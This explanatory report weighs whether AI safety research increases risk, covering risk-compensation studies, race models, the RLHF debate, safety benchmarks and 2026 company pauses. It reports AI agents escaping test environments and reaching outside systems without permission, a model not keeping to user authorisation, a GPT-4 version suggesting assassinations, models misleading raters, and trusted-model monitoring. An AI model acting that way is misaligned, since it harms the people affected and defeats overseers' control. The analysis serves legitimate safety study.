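The best-known study is *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), by the University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman. In the late 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded dashboards, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be about 20% higher without them. Peltzman used data from before the rules to estimate how death rates varied with factors such as income, alcohol use and the number of young drivers. He then projected what the death rate would have been without the rules, and found that the actual rate was no lower overall. One of his two sets of data suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians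 died and there were more non-fatal accidents. That is what one would expect if drivers who felt better protected drove less carefully.

Later researchers found that Peltzman's result depended heavily on how he had set up his projection. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham found some extra risk-taking but concluded that the rules had saved lives overall. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that state laws requiring drivers to wear seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than officials had predicted. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers put other people in more danger. A 1990 OECD review concluded that drivers adapt to safety measures, and that this usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it.

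People can completely offset a safety improvement by taking more risks. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich followed a fleet of taxis, some of which had anti-lock brakes. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers drove less carefully.

James Hedlund, who reviewed this research in 2000, suggested that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure by taking extra risk if they notice the measure, if it affects them directly, if they have something to gain from the extra risk, and if nobody is controlling their behaviour. Most drivers never think about the steering column, but they feel anti-lock brakes working. A taxi driver who can stop more quickly can also drive faster and earn more.

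AI companies seem to meet all four conditions. They test their own safety measures, earn money by releasing stronger models, and mostly set their own pace. That is a reason to expect some risk compensation, but studies of drivers can't show how much.

### A developer who chooses a speed

A simple illustration, again with invented numbers, shows how safety research could raise the risk of disaster. A developer chooses a speed x between 0 and 1 and gains x from going at that speed. A disaster costs it 1 and has a probability of x²/k, where k is the amount of safety knowledge. Going faster is therefore more dangerous, but more knowledge makes any given speed safer. The developer's expected payoff is

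x − x²/k.

This is highest when x = k/2, or when x = 1 if k/2 is more than 1.

| Safety knowledge (k) | Best speed (x) | Risk of disaster | Risk if the speed had stayed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 6.25% |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 3.1% |

When safety knowledge doubles from 1 to 2, the risk doubles from 25% to 50%, because the developer also doubles its speed. If the speed had stayed constant, the risk would have halved. Once the developer reaches the speed limit, further knowledge reduces the risk, but the risk doesn't return to 25% until knowledge reaches 4.

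The developer has good reason to welcome the research throughout. When k rises from 1 to 2, its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.5 even though disaster is twice as likely. The developer's neighbours, who would suffer from a disaster but get none of the gain, are worse off. The extra danger in this example comes from the speed of a single project, whereas the break-even rule at the start of this report counted extra projects.

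The result depends on how much the developer values extra speed. If the gain is the natural logarithm of x, each further increase in speed is worth less than the one before. The best speed is then the square root of k/2. Until the developer reaches the limit, the risk stays at 50% regardless of safety knowledge, which is the complete offset that Peltzman thought he had found.

The value of speed can also fall off faster than that. A commuter saves much more time by going from 20 to 40 miles an hour than from 60 to 80, because journey time is proportional to 1 divided by the speed. If we replace the developer's gain from speed with a loss of 1/x, where x is the speed, each doubling of safety knowledge below the limit reduces the risk by about 21%. The risk would halve if the speed didn't change, so going faster cancels part of the benefit. The same safety research could therefore be harmful,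 useless or helpful, depending on what the developer gains by going faster.

### Races between states and between companies

A developer with a rival has another reason to hurry. In the first version of the illustration, suppose each unit of speed is worth 1.5 instead of 1, because it also gains ground on a competitor. The best speed becomes 0.75k. The developer reaches its top speed when k is about 1.33 instead of 2, and the risk of disaster at that point is 75%. Competition raises the peak risk, but safety research also starts to reduce the risk at a lower k, because the developer is already going as fast as it can.

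In a preliminary working paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a similar pattern in a model of two rival states. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology and has a chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state loses 1 in a disaster, nothing if it wins, and between 0 and 1 if its rival wins, depending on the enmity between them.

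In one of their examples, enmity is low, at 0.3, and one state starts ahead. If an attempt to deploy the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can wait, and use only the safer version if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. In this example, lowering the risk per attempt from 22% to 16% therefore raises the total risk of disaster from about 4% to about 17%, because the states no longer hold back.

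Once the states are deploying their most powerful versions, any further safety improvement reduces the total risk. Bitter rivals reach this point at a lower level of safety, because they are willing to deploy a more dangerous technology. Safety research is therefore more likely to increase the total risk when the rivals are moderate than when they are bitter, although bitter rivals always face at least as much total risk, other things being equal.

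This result mainly assumes that states can wait and would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. A very dangerous technology therefore deters them, and making it somewhat safer can remove the deterrent. Stafford and colleagues also consider only the least dangerous equilibrium, the safest pattern of behaviour that neither state would want to depart from, so real states might do worse.

They also find that a close race is not always the most dangerous. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it may cut corners because that is its only chance of winning. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up. A laggard too far behind to win even by cutting corners has little reason to cut them.

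Trager and co-authors also developed a safety-performance trade-off model, in which competing developers decide how much to spend on performance and how much on safety. A better-performing system is more likely to win but also more dangerous. When safety becomes cheaper, a developer can buy more of it or put the savings into performance. The total risk can rise or fall depending on which response is stronger. The most important assumption here is that performance itself adds danger. Without it, putting the savings into performance would not make a disaster more likely.

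In a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two AI firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they find that the firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Holding back is also harder if the firms can hide what their systems can do. The finding about risk depends on both firms sharing the danger, which gives each its own reason to fear the race. It suggests that safety work could turn a race that firms would avoid into one they would keep running, but only if it reduced the risk enough to move them from the high-risk case to the low-risk one.

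Gan reports that Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found that when an industry's resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share of those resources into speed. In their model the total pool of resources is fixed, so new companies do not bring extra resources for safety.

In Gan's model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The first company to reach the end has the best chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. When the companies race, they take 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If they all had to follow the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69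 months and the risk would be about 4%.

More safety work helps in this model, but much less than slowing down does. The companies initially use 5% of their computing power for safety research. If a rule made them all use 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. Slowing down is so effective because Gan assumes that safety knowledge builds up steadily with time, and that it would grow at half the normal rate even without any computing power. After 18 months this knowledge has reduced the danger from a system of a given capability by about 79%, and after 69 months by more than 99%. If safety knowledge did not grow, going slowly would lose most of its advantage and could add to the danger, since people would live with risky systems for longer.

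Gan takes his starting figures of 18 months and 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. He also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and infers from this how strongly they must care about winning. That assumption makes it less surprising that he attributes most of the excess risk to the contest for the prize. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains less than half of the excess on average.

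He applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In the model, the audits may reduce risk by encouraging safety work, but they don't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from hurrying.

Competition can also encourage safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a company that sells access to an AI model and the competing businesses that use the model, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The company that supplies the model may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Tsoy's result depends on accidents costing the businesses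 money, and he excludes catastrophic risks. The result may describe the market for polite and accurate chatbots well, but it is little evidence about a race in which outsiders would bear most of the harm.

### A race experiment with real people

All of these models assume that people respond to risk in a calculated way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how pairs of online participants behaved in a simple race. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of the experiment's currency,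 which the two shared if they tied.

Participants who won or tied could still lose their entire payoff in a setback if they had played Unsafe. The probability of this setback rose with how often they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for those who had always done so.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would play Safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but there was no significant difference. They also predicted that people who were more willing to gamble in a separate test would play Unsafe more often, and the data didn't support that either.

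Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants copied their rivals. When the two companies were level and a participant had just played Safe, her odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if her rival had just played Unsafe. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the title, that people take more risks when they fall behind. It was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For participants who had just played Unsafe against a rival who played Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The two researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance, so others would need to repeat the experiment to confirm the results.

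Participants in the 10% group tended to play Unsafe more often than the others, which is consistent with risk compensation, but after the first round the difference was not statistically significant. If people in a race pay little attention to the size of the risk, making the technology safer won't make them much more reckless, and most of the safety gain will remain. But with only 172 pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The risk also fell only on the participant who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm people who had no part in the race.

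## Does AI safety research bring dangerous systems sooner?

The race models in the previous section treat safety knowledge as a single quantity, but safety researchers do many kinds of work. Critics describe two ways this work can hasten dangerous AI. A safety method may make products more useful, which brings in money for building stronger systems. Solving a safety problem may also remove a company's or government's reason to wait. Some work does only one of these. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow anthrax earns little from ordinary users, but it may resolve the last concern holding up a release.

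### How a safety method became a product

A language model first learns to predict the next word in vast quantities of text. At that stage it is awkward to use. If someone types in a question, the model may simply add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes this in three steps:

1. People compare several of the model's answers to the same request and rank them.
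2. A second model learns from these rankings to predict how highly people would rate any answer.
3. The developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

The result depends on what the raters reward. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI used the method on GPT-4 twice, first to make it as helpful as possible and then to make it refuse harmful requests. Between the two rounds, a tester posing as an anti-AI radical got the model to suggest assassinating specific leaders in the field, whom it named. OpenAI never planned to release that version.

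Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as alignment research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He expected problems with simply training AI on people's judgements of its actions, because people cannot always tell whether an action is good, and a deceptive system might behave well until nobody could stop it. But the more ambitious methods he had in mind, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also required a model to learn from a limited amount of expensive human judgement. Most researchers he had spoken to before 2017 thought that was impractical, so he set out to show that it could work.

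An OpenAI team that Christiano later led finished its first such project with language models in 2019, and a follow-up seemed good enough to use in products. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022.

### Christiano's defence and his critics

Christiano thinks the method made little difference to revenue at first. Developers could have trained models to imitate good answers, which he says works nearly as well, and could have fixed many obvious faults with cruder tricks. Companies would have adopted human feedback later anyway. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on the method and on early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

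He also doubts that a delay would have been worth much. He thinks that if chatbots had stayed clumsy, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly when they noticed their mistake. He expects most useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the failures they fear. He compares keeping AI unhelpful on purpose to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public turns against them.

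He thought the benefit was that researchers could move on to harder problems. It is difficult to interest people in a method's flaws before anyone has got it working. Once it works, researchers can produce realistic examples of a model misleading the people who rate it.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged the claim about revenue. He argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He valued the effect of ChatGPT, including the race it set off between Google and Microsoft, at about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was built for conversation and easy to try, and because the public had not noticed how good the models had become. He thought people would have noticed anyway by the release of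 GPT-4.

Two comparisons bear on this dispute, but neither settles it. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3 that imitated highly rated answers and another trained with the full method. Christiano cited side-by-side tests in which the second was only modestly better. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data between versions. A critic then cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose bad behaviour in public made it much less viable as a product. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it on example conversations without human feedback. If that guess was right, imitation was a much worse substitute than Christiano claimed, at least for this one product.

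They came closer to agreeing on the numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so his $10 billion increased it by 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that it would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by a week or two. He guessed one to four weeks for the whole ChatGPT release. Habryka thought the extra money would do three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building AGI.

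How much a few weeks matter depends on how many are left. The table shows how much more productive a method must make safety researchers in the remaining weeks to make up for the time lost by using it, assuming they would otherwise get the same amount done every week. Four weeks is the top of Christiano's range, and 20 weeks is five times that.

| Time left before dangerous AI | If the method costs 4 weeks | If it costs 20 weeks |
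|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.8% | 4% |
| 2 years | 4% | 24% |

Teaching a whole field to train models on human judgement could plausibly make it 4% more productive, but a 24% gain is much harder to believe. The same research could therefore be worth doing if dangerous AI is a decade away and a 4% gain is enough, but not if it is two years away and the gain must be 24%. The case for early work is stronger still if early weeks are less productive than late ones, as Christiano believes.

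Another critic argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if other people would have developed the method anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, can matter a great deal, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That is a fair reply, but it limits his defence, because the sooner companies would have adopted the method without him, the less his head start can have done for safety. In Christiano's view, the most compelling argument against his impact is that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3. If researchers had to wait for stronger models anyway, they gained less from having the method early.

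### Wei Dai's argument about obscure problems

The second route can operate even if safety work earns no money. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) distinguishes legible problems, which company leaders and officials understand, from illegible ones, which are obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Dai argues that leaders and officials are unlikely to deploy a system, or allow others to, while a legible problem appears unsolved, but may well go ahead without a solution to an illegible one.

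Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, argues that if leaders delay deployment only until the legible problems are solved, solving those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the others. Work on highly legible problems may then do little good or even do harm, much as work on capabilities does. Making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. A researcher who gets an obscure problem noticed should therefore consider moving to another, if any remain.

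Dai says he got the idea while trying to work out why he felt bad about Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic, even though he had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety. He realised that he wanted them to work on the obscure problems. A reader suggested that someone could join Anthropic to explain those problems to its staff, and Dai agreed that this was a good point. His argument is therefore about which problems people choose, and only indirectly about where they work.

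Dai's examples of legible problems for most companies include a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons. He suggests that the most legible problem for xAI, Elon Musk's company, is probably "wokeness". He left examples of obscure problems out of the original post because readers who didn't recognise them as problems would dismiss them. He later listed many, such as whether the power AI gives people would corrupt their values, and whether AI systems will be any good at philosophy.

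### Will leaders wait?

Several readers objected that leaders may deploy a system without solving its known problems. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought competition would push companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

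In a hypothetical example, a legible problem will take six years to solve and an obscure one will take eight. Extra researchers can cut two years from either problem, or they can work on making the obscure one legible.

| What the extra researchers do | If leaders wait for the problems they can see | If leaders deploy in year 4 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deployment in year 6, obscure problem unsolved | Both problems unsolved |
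| Work on the legible problem | Deployment in year 4, obscure problem unsolved | Only the obscure problem unsolved |
| Work on the obscure problem | Deployment in year 6, both solved | Both problems unsolved |
| Make the obscure problem legible | Deployment in year 8, both solved | Both problems unsolved |

Working on the legible problem is the only choice that helps if leaders would deploy without waiting for it to be solved. If they would wait, it is the worst choice, because it brings deployment forward by two years and solves nothing that leaders would have ignored.

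Dai answered that his argument still applies to whichever problems really do hold up deployment. That keeps the argument valid but doesn't establish how many such problems there are. One commenter argued that Anthropic would never delay a model because of flaws in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. If so, Carlsmith could improve that document without bringing any release forward. But as another reader argued, current models aren't that dangerous, so companies' willingness to release them is weak evidence about what they would do with far more dangerous ones.

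The answer affects what people work on. One reader said the post had made them care slightly less about protecting against AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. If companies would have released the models anyway, a shift like that makes everyone less safe without delaying their release.

### Easier problems and plain improvements

Another objection is that researchers may need to solve easier problems before harder ones. Dai draws this objection from Christiano's defence of human feedback, which was meant as a step towards supervising AI that people cannot easily check. Dai doubts that the harder problem depends so closely on the easier one, and that the proposed solutions to the harder one are promising. He also asks whether even more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

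A related objection is that problems are often easiest to solve once they become legible, because researchers can then run experiments on them. Someone who leaves a problem at that point may leave just as progress becomes possible. Dai's argument compares problems that are equally easy to solve, but legible problems will often be easier.

Other readers distrusted the form of the argument, under which people should forgo a plain improvement because someone else will respond badly to it. By the same reasoning, seat belts would be wrong, as would any repair that makes a risky activity more attractive. Dai replied that the case against capabilities research has the same form, because a more capable system does harm only if someone deploys it before it is safe or fails to secure it. People who think capabilities research is harmful therefore cannot reject his argument just because it depends on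 other people's bad decisions. One objector answered that capabilities research involves building the dangerous thing itself, and Dai asked about a theoretical advance that involves building nothing. Dai is right that indirect harm counts, but someone who predicts a bad response also has to estimate how large it will be, and he does not.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He worries less about false confidence than about solutions to legible problems making the obscure ones worse. His main example is training on human feedback, which may teach a model to do things that look fine to raters but are not. Christiano had already considered this danger and argued that researchers can still study the faults this training hides by training models without it, and that if it weren't available, companies would cover up the same faults in cruder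 ways.

One reader thought the two camps mostly agree about the logic and disagree about which problems leaders will notice in time. If AI's faults become obvious as it grows more capable, researchers should prepare solutions before companies ask for them, but somebody has to point out any faults that would otherwise stay hidden until after deployment. Dai expects many philosophical problems to stay hidden. He thinks it may matter most to convince leaders that they probably cannot see some important problems, so that they stop treating a list of solved problems as permission to deploy.

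### What safety benchmarks measured in 2024

Both routes would be easier to judge if people could tell progress in safety from ordinary progress in AI. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can distinguish the two.

They gathered the scores of dozens of language models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into a single capabilities score for each model, weighting the tests so that the combined scores varied as much as possible between models. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation across the tests. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.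 For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with one another.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (two benchmarks) | 62% and 79% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Hard questions used to study human oversight of AI (two benchmarks) | 78% and 89% |
| Social bias (three benchmarks) | −37% to 33% |
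| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards (three benchmarks) | −43% to −28% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (three subjects) | −88% to −81% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked general capability. A company could improve its results on these just by training a bigger model, and present this as progress in safety. More capable models did worse on some others. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they knew more about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking.

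Small differences in design changed the result. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of calibration had a correlation of only 20% with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of about 96%, because a model can improve its Brier score just by getting more answers right. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two methods on the same model, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

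The study does not show that safety research speeds up AI, because a high correlation means only that more capable models score better, whatever made them more capable. It does suggest that safety researchers add least on benchmarks with high correlations, since larger models are likely to improve on those without their help. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, because a useless test would also have one.

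These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they can change. One benchmark in the study consisted of questions that people had written to fool the best models of the time. Ren and colleagues think it may once have measured something distinct from capabilities, but by 2024 its correlation with them was 82%. They therefore advised developers to report the correlation for every new safety benchmark and to recheck it as training methods change.

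### What the companies chose to study

Funders need to know what safety research companies already do in order to judge whether a grant would only replace company money. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 relevant papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

Thirty-one of these papers were about improving human feedback. Another 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a model produces its answers from the numbers inside it. Ten dealt with reliability on unusual inputs and nine with testing models for dangerous properties. The remaining 11 covered the other seven topics.

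Delaney and colleagues also asked how each topic might help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback does well on all three. Interpretability helps less directly, but Guest and colleagues cite one team that found a way for models to handle longer texts and said it could not have done so without ideas from interpretability research.

They identified three topics that companies had little incentive to study:

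- Model organisms of misalignment, which are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately build to show a fault such as deception. There was one paper. These demonstrations can alarm the public and encourage regulation, and a company that has documented a danger may find it harder to defend itself in court.
- Multi-agent safety, which concerns harm from AI systems interacting with each other. There were no papers. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to say which company is to blame.
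- Safety by design, which means looking for a fundamentally safer way to build AI than current methods. There were two papers. The work would take years and might produce less capable systems at first.

The count omits unpublished work and some papers outside its search terms, including DeepMind research on cooperation between AI systems. Anthropic researchers had also pioneered model organisms, despite the incentives. Still, the count includes only three papers on the three neglected topics combined, compared with 31 on human feedback.

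### Do careful companies fall behind?

A 2026 forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that safety methods are expensive and that only careful companies pay for them. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) This is almost the opposite of the first route, where safety methods pay for themselves.

The argument assumes that companies with more capable AI improve it faster, that careful companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones, and that reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also assumes that, without strong regulation, careful companies adopt more of the safeguards that researchers propose. On these assumptions, each new safeguard slows careful companies more than reckless ones, until a reckless company leads the field. Less safety research would keep careful companies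 closer to the front, and enforced rules would slow every company down.

The post's author considers the second premise perhaps the weakest. Careful companies use computing power on tests, retrain models that fail and sometimes refuse profitable contracts. The post cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products. But customers may prefer a supplier that won't leak their data, and a reckless company may lose time recovering from its own accidents. Even the worst companies might adopt a little of the research and become safer as a result. The author concedes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, which is evidence that safeguards have not put the careful ones far behind so far.

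Even if the premises hold, the argument applies mainly to expensive precautions that a rival can skip. A cheaper test, or a safeguard that customers want, would narrow the gap.

### Which safety work escapes these objections?

The table applies the three objections to several kinds of work. The entries are judgements, and the details of a project could change them.

| Kind of work | Does it make products more useful? | Does it remove a reason to wait? | Does it put careful companies at a disadvantage? |
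|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | Yes | Yes | No, it pays for itself |
| Stopping models from helping with bioweapons | Slightly | Yes | Somewhat |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Slightly | Only if the model passes | Yes, if rivals skip the tests |
| Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do | Slightly | Yes | Somewhat |
| Demonstrating deception in simple models | No | No, it may add one | Only if careful companies alone respond |
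| Solving problems that leaders don't yet see | Usually not | No | Only if the solution is costly |
| Safety standards that bind every company | Usually not | Possibly, for companies that comply | No |

Demonstrating deception in simple models best avoids these objections. It can turn an obscure problem into a legible one, as Dai recommends, and Guest and colleagues list it among the work that reduces risk most for each gain in usefulness. Companies have little commercial reason to do it, so outside funding is less likely to replace work they would have paid for. Solving obscure problems also avoids the objections, but a company may never use a solution to a problem it doesn't recognise.

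Research on limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do is harder to judge. In one method, a weaker, trusted model checks the code that a stronger one writes. This could prevent a disaster, but Delaney and colleagues note that it may also make it feasible to deploy a system that does not share its developer's aims. It brings deployment forward only if the company would otherwise have held the system back.

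The same test applies to safeguards against bioweapons. If a company would release its model either way, better safeguards protect people without bringing the release forward. If the company would otherwise have waited, the safeguards still protect people from bioweapons, but they also bring forward the release and any dangers that nobody has noticed.

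## Have safety teams restrained AI companies or given them cover?

Whether safety research leads to earlier releases depends partly on whether AI companies hold anything back when their own staff find a problem. In 2026 they did so several times. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training, and OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release. In the same year, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers.

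### Perceived and actual safety

Remmelt Ellen makes the strongest version of the charge that safety teams give companies cover. An AI company depends on investors, customers, recruits and officials, who would withdraw support if they thought its systems were too dangerous. Few of them can check how dangerous the systems are, so they rely mostly on what they hear and read. A safety team therefore affects how safe the systems appear as well as how safe they are, and Ellen thinks it affects appearances much more.

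In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen argues that very general AI cannot be made safe at the current pace, because engineers make models more complex, and connect them to more outside systems, faster than anyone can invent methods for containing them. In Ellen's view, safety research can make a real difference to a small system with one narrow purpose, but not to one meant to do everything for everyone. If Ellen is right, safety research on very general AI adds almost no safety, and almost any trust it earns is misplaced. Ellen also expects competition to pull safety researchers into product work, since managers can tell them to do it or leave.

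A commenter objected that Ellen's argument implied that AI companies should spend less on safety. The commenter couldn't rule this out but wanted much stronger arguments before believing it. Ellen answered that the only approach likely to work is for other people to restrict the companies, which they will do only if they see a danger. In Ellen's view, research that makes the companies look safe prevents such restrictions and has very little benefit.

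The commenter agreed that this conclusion follows from Ellen's premise, but doubted the premise. Methods for controlling AI may only need to work until AI systems can do much of the remaining safety research. Outsiders can also hardly tell a good safety team from a poor one. If so, an able researcher who joins a company makes its systems safer without making it look much safer, because the company would look about as safe with someone worse in her place.

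That is a good reply for one person deciding whether to take a job, but Ellen wants many people to refuse together. If careers organisations such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, people would notice, even though nobody notices a single refusal. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that working at an AI company, even outside safety, can be the best step for some readers.

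Ellen and the commenter also disagreed about what happens when a safety team finds something alarming. The commenter thought that staff who test a model for dangerous abilities could make the company look less safe, and early enough to help. Ellen thought the company would use the testing as marketing, because a model that needs its own monitoring team sounds powerful.

### Karnofsky's case for a safety-minded company

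Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. He explained his reasons that July in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. He is not a neutral witness, because his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in it. He thinks a company with some of the most capable models can reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't:

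- It can develop safety measures that are cheap enough for its rivals to copy. One example is a set of filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help.
- It can try out practices that governments could later require of every company.
- It can study what powerful models actually do, and publish evidence of the dangers.

He also hopes that careful companies will attract the best staff, so that the others have to become more careful to compete for them.

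Karnofsky compares this to a campaign that Open Philanthropy funded to improve the lives of hens. Campaigners asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. The companies often agreed quickly, because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity. He thinks they have kept perhaps half of the promises or more. A law would have done more for the hens but would have been much harder to get. He likewise thinks AI cannot become really safe without government policy, and that companies should make things better in the meantime.

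The grocers changed because outsiders made them look bad. Ellen worries that if an AI company already looks responsible because of its safety team, outsiders will have less power to embarrass it into doing more.

There is some evidence that companies and governments copy safety practices. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before it trained or released more dangerous models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year, and in 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish one. This is close to what Karnofsky hopes for, but governments were also pressing companies to write such policies, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive.

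### What the companies stopped in 2026

Most of the pauses in 2026 came after AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, got out of their test or training environments and reached outside systems without permission.

| What stopped | Reason the company gave | How long | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | The July incident, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks | Two weeks | Resumed in August |
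| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| Some of Anthropic's reinforcement learning | Its own models' unauthorised actions | Several weeks | Probably resumed |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet in September | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably keep to what users had authorised | For good | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
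| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | More time to improve safeguards | At least six weeks | On hold until January |
| General release of Anthropic's new advanced models | Safety measures had to keep up with development | Announced on 30 November | On hold |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first pause. Straight after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it planned to release next. During the two-week pause, its staff strengthened the research systems and attacked them to look for weaknesses. Smaller training runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI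 restarted the largest run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the new measures were simply a reaction to the incident and presented them as part of a general tightening of standards. But OpenAI's own account shows that the incident exposed a gap in its monitoring, which had covered the work it considered riskiest but not every training run in which a model used tools. Automated monitors now check all such runs for its stronger models. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

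This gap is evidence for Ellen's view, because OpenAI already had safety teams and a published framework, and its precautions were still weaker than outsiders might have assumed. The repair is evidence for Karnofsky's view, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. Karnofsky's plan depends on safety measures that require very few resources, and a rival that hadn't recently had an embarrassing accident might not accept that much extra computing.

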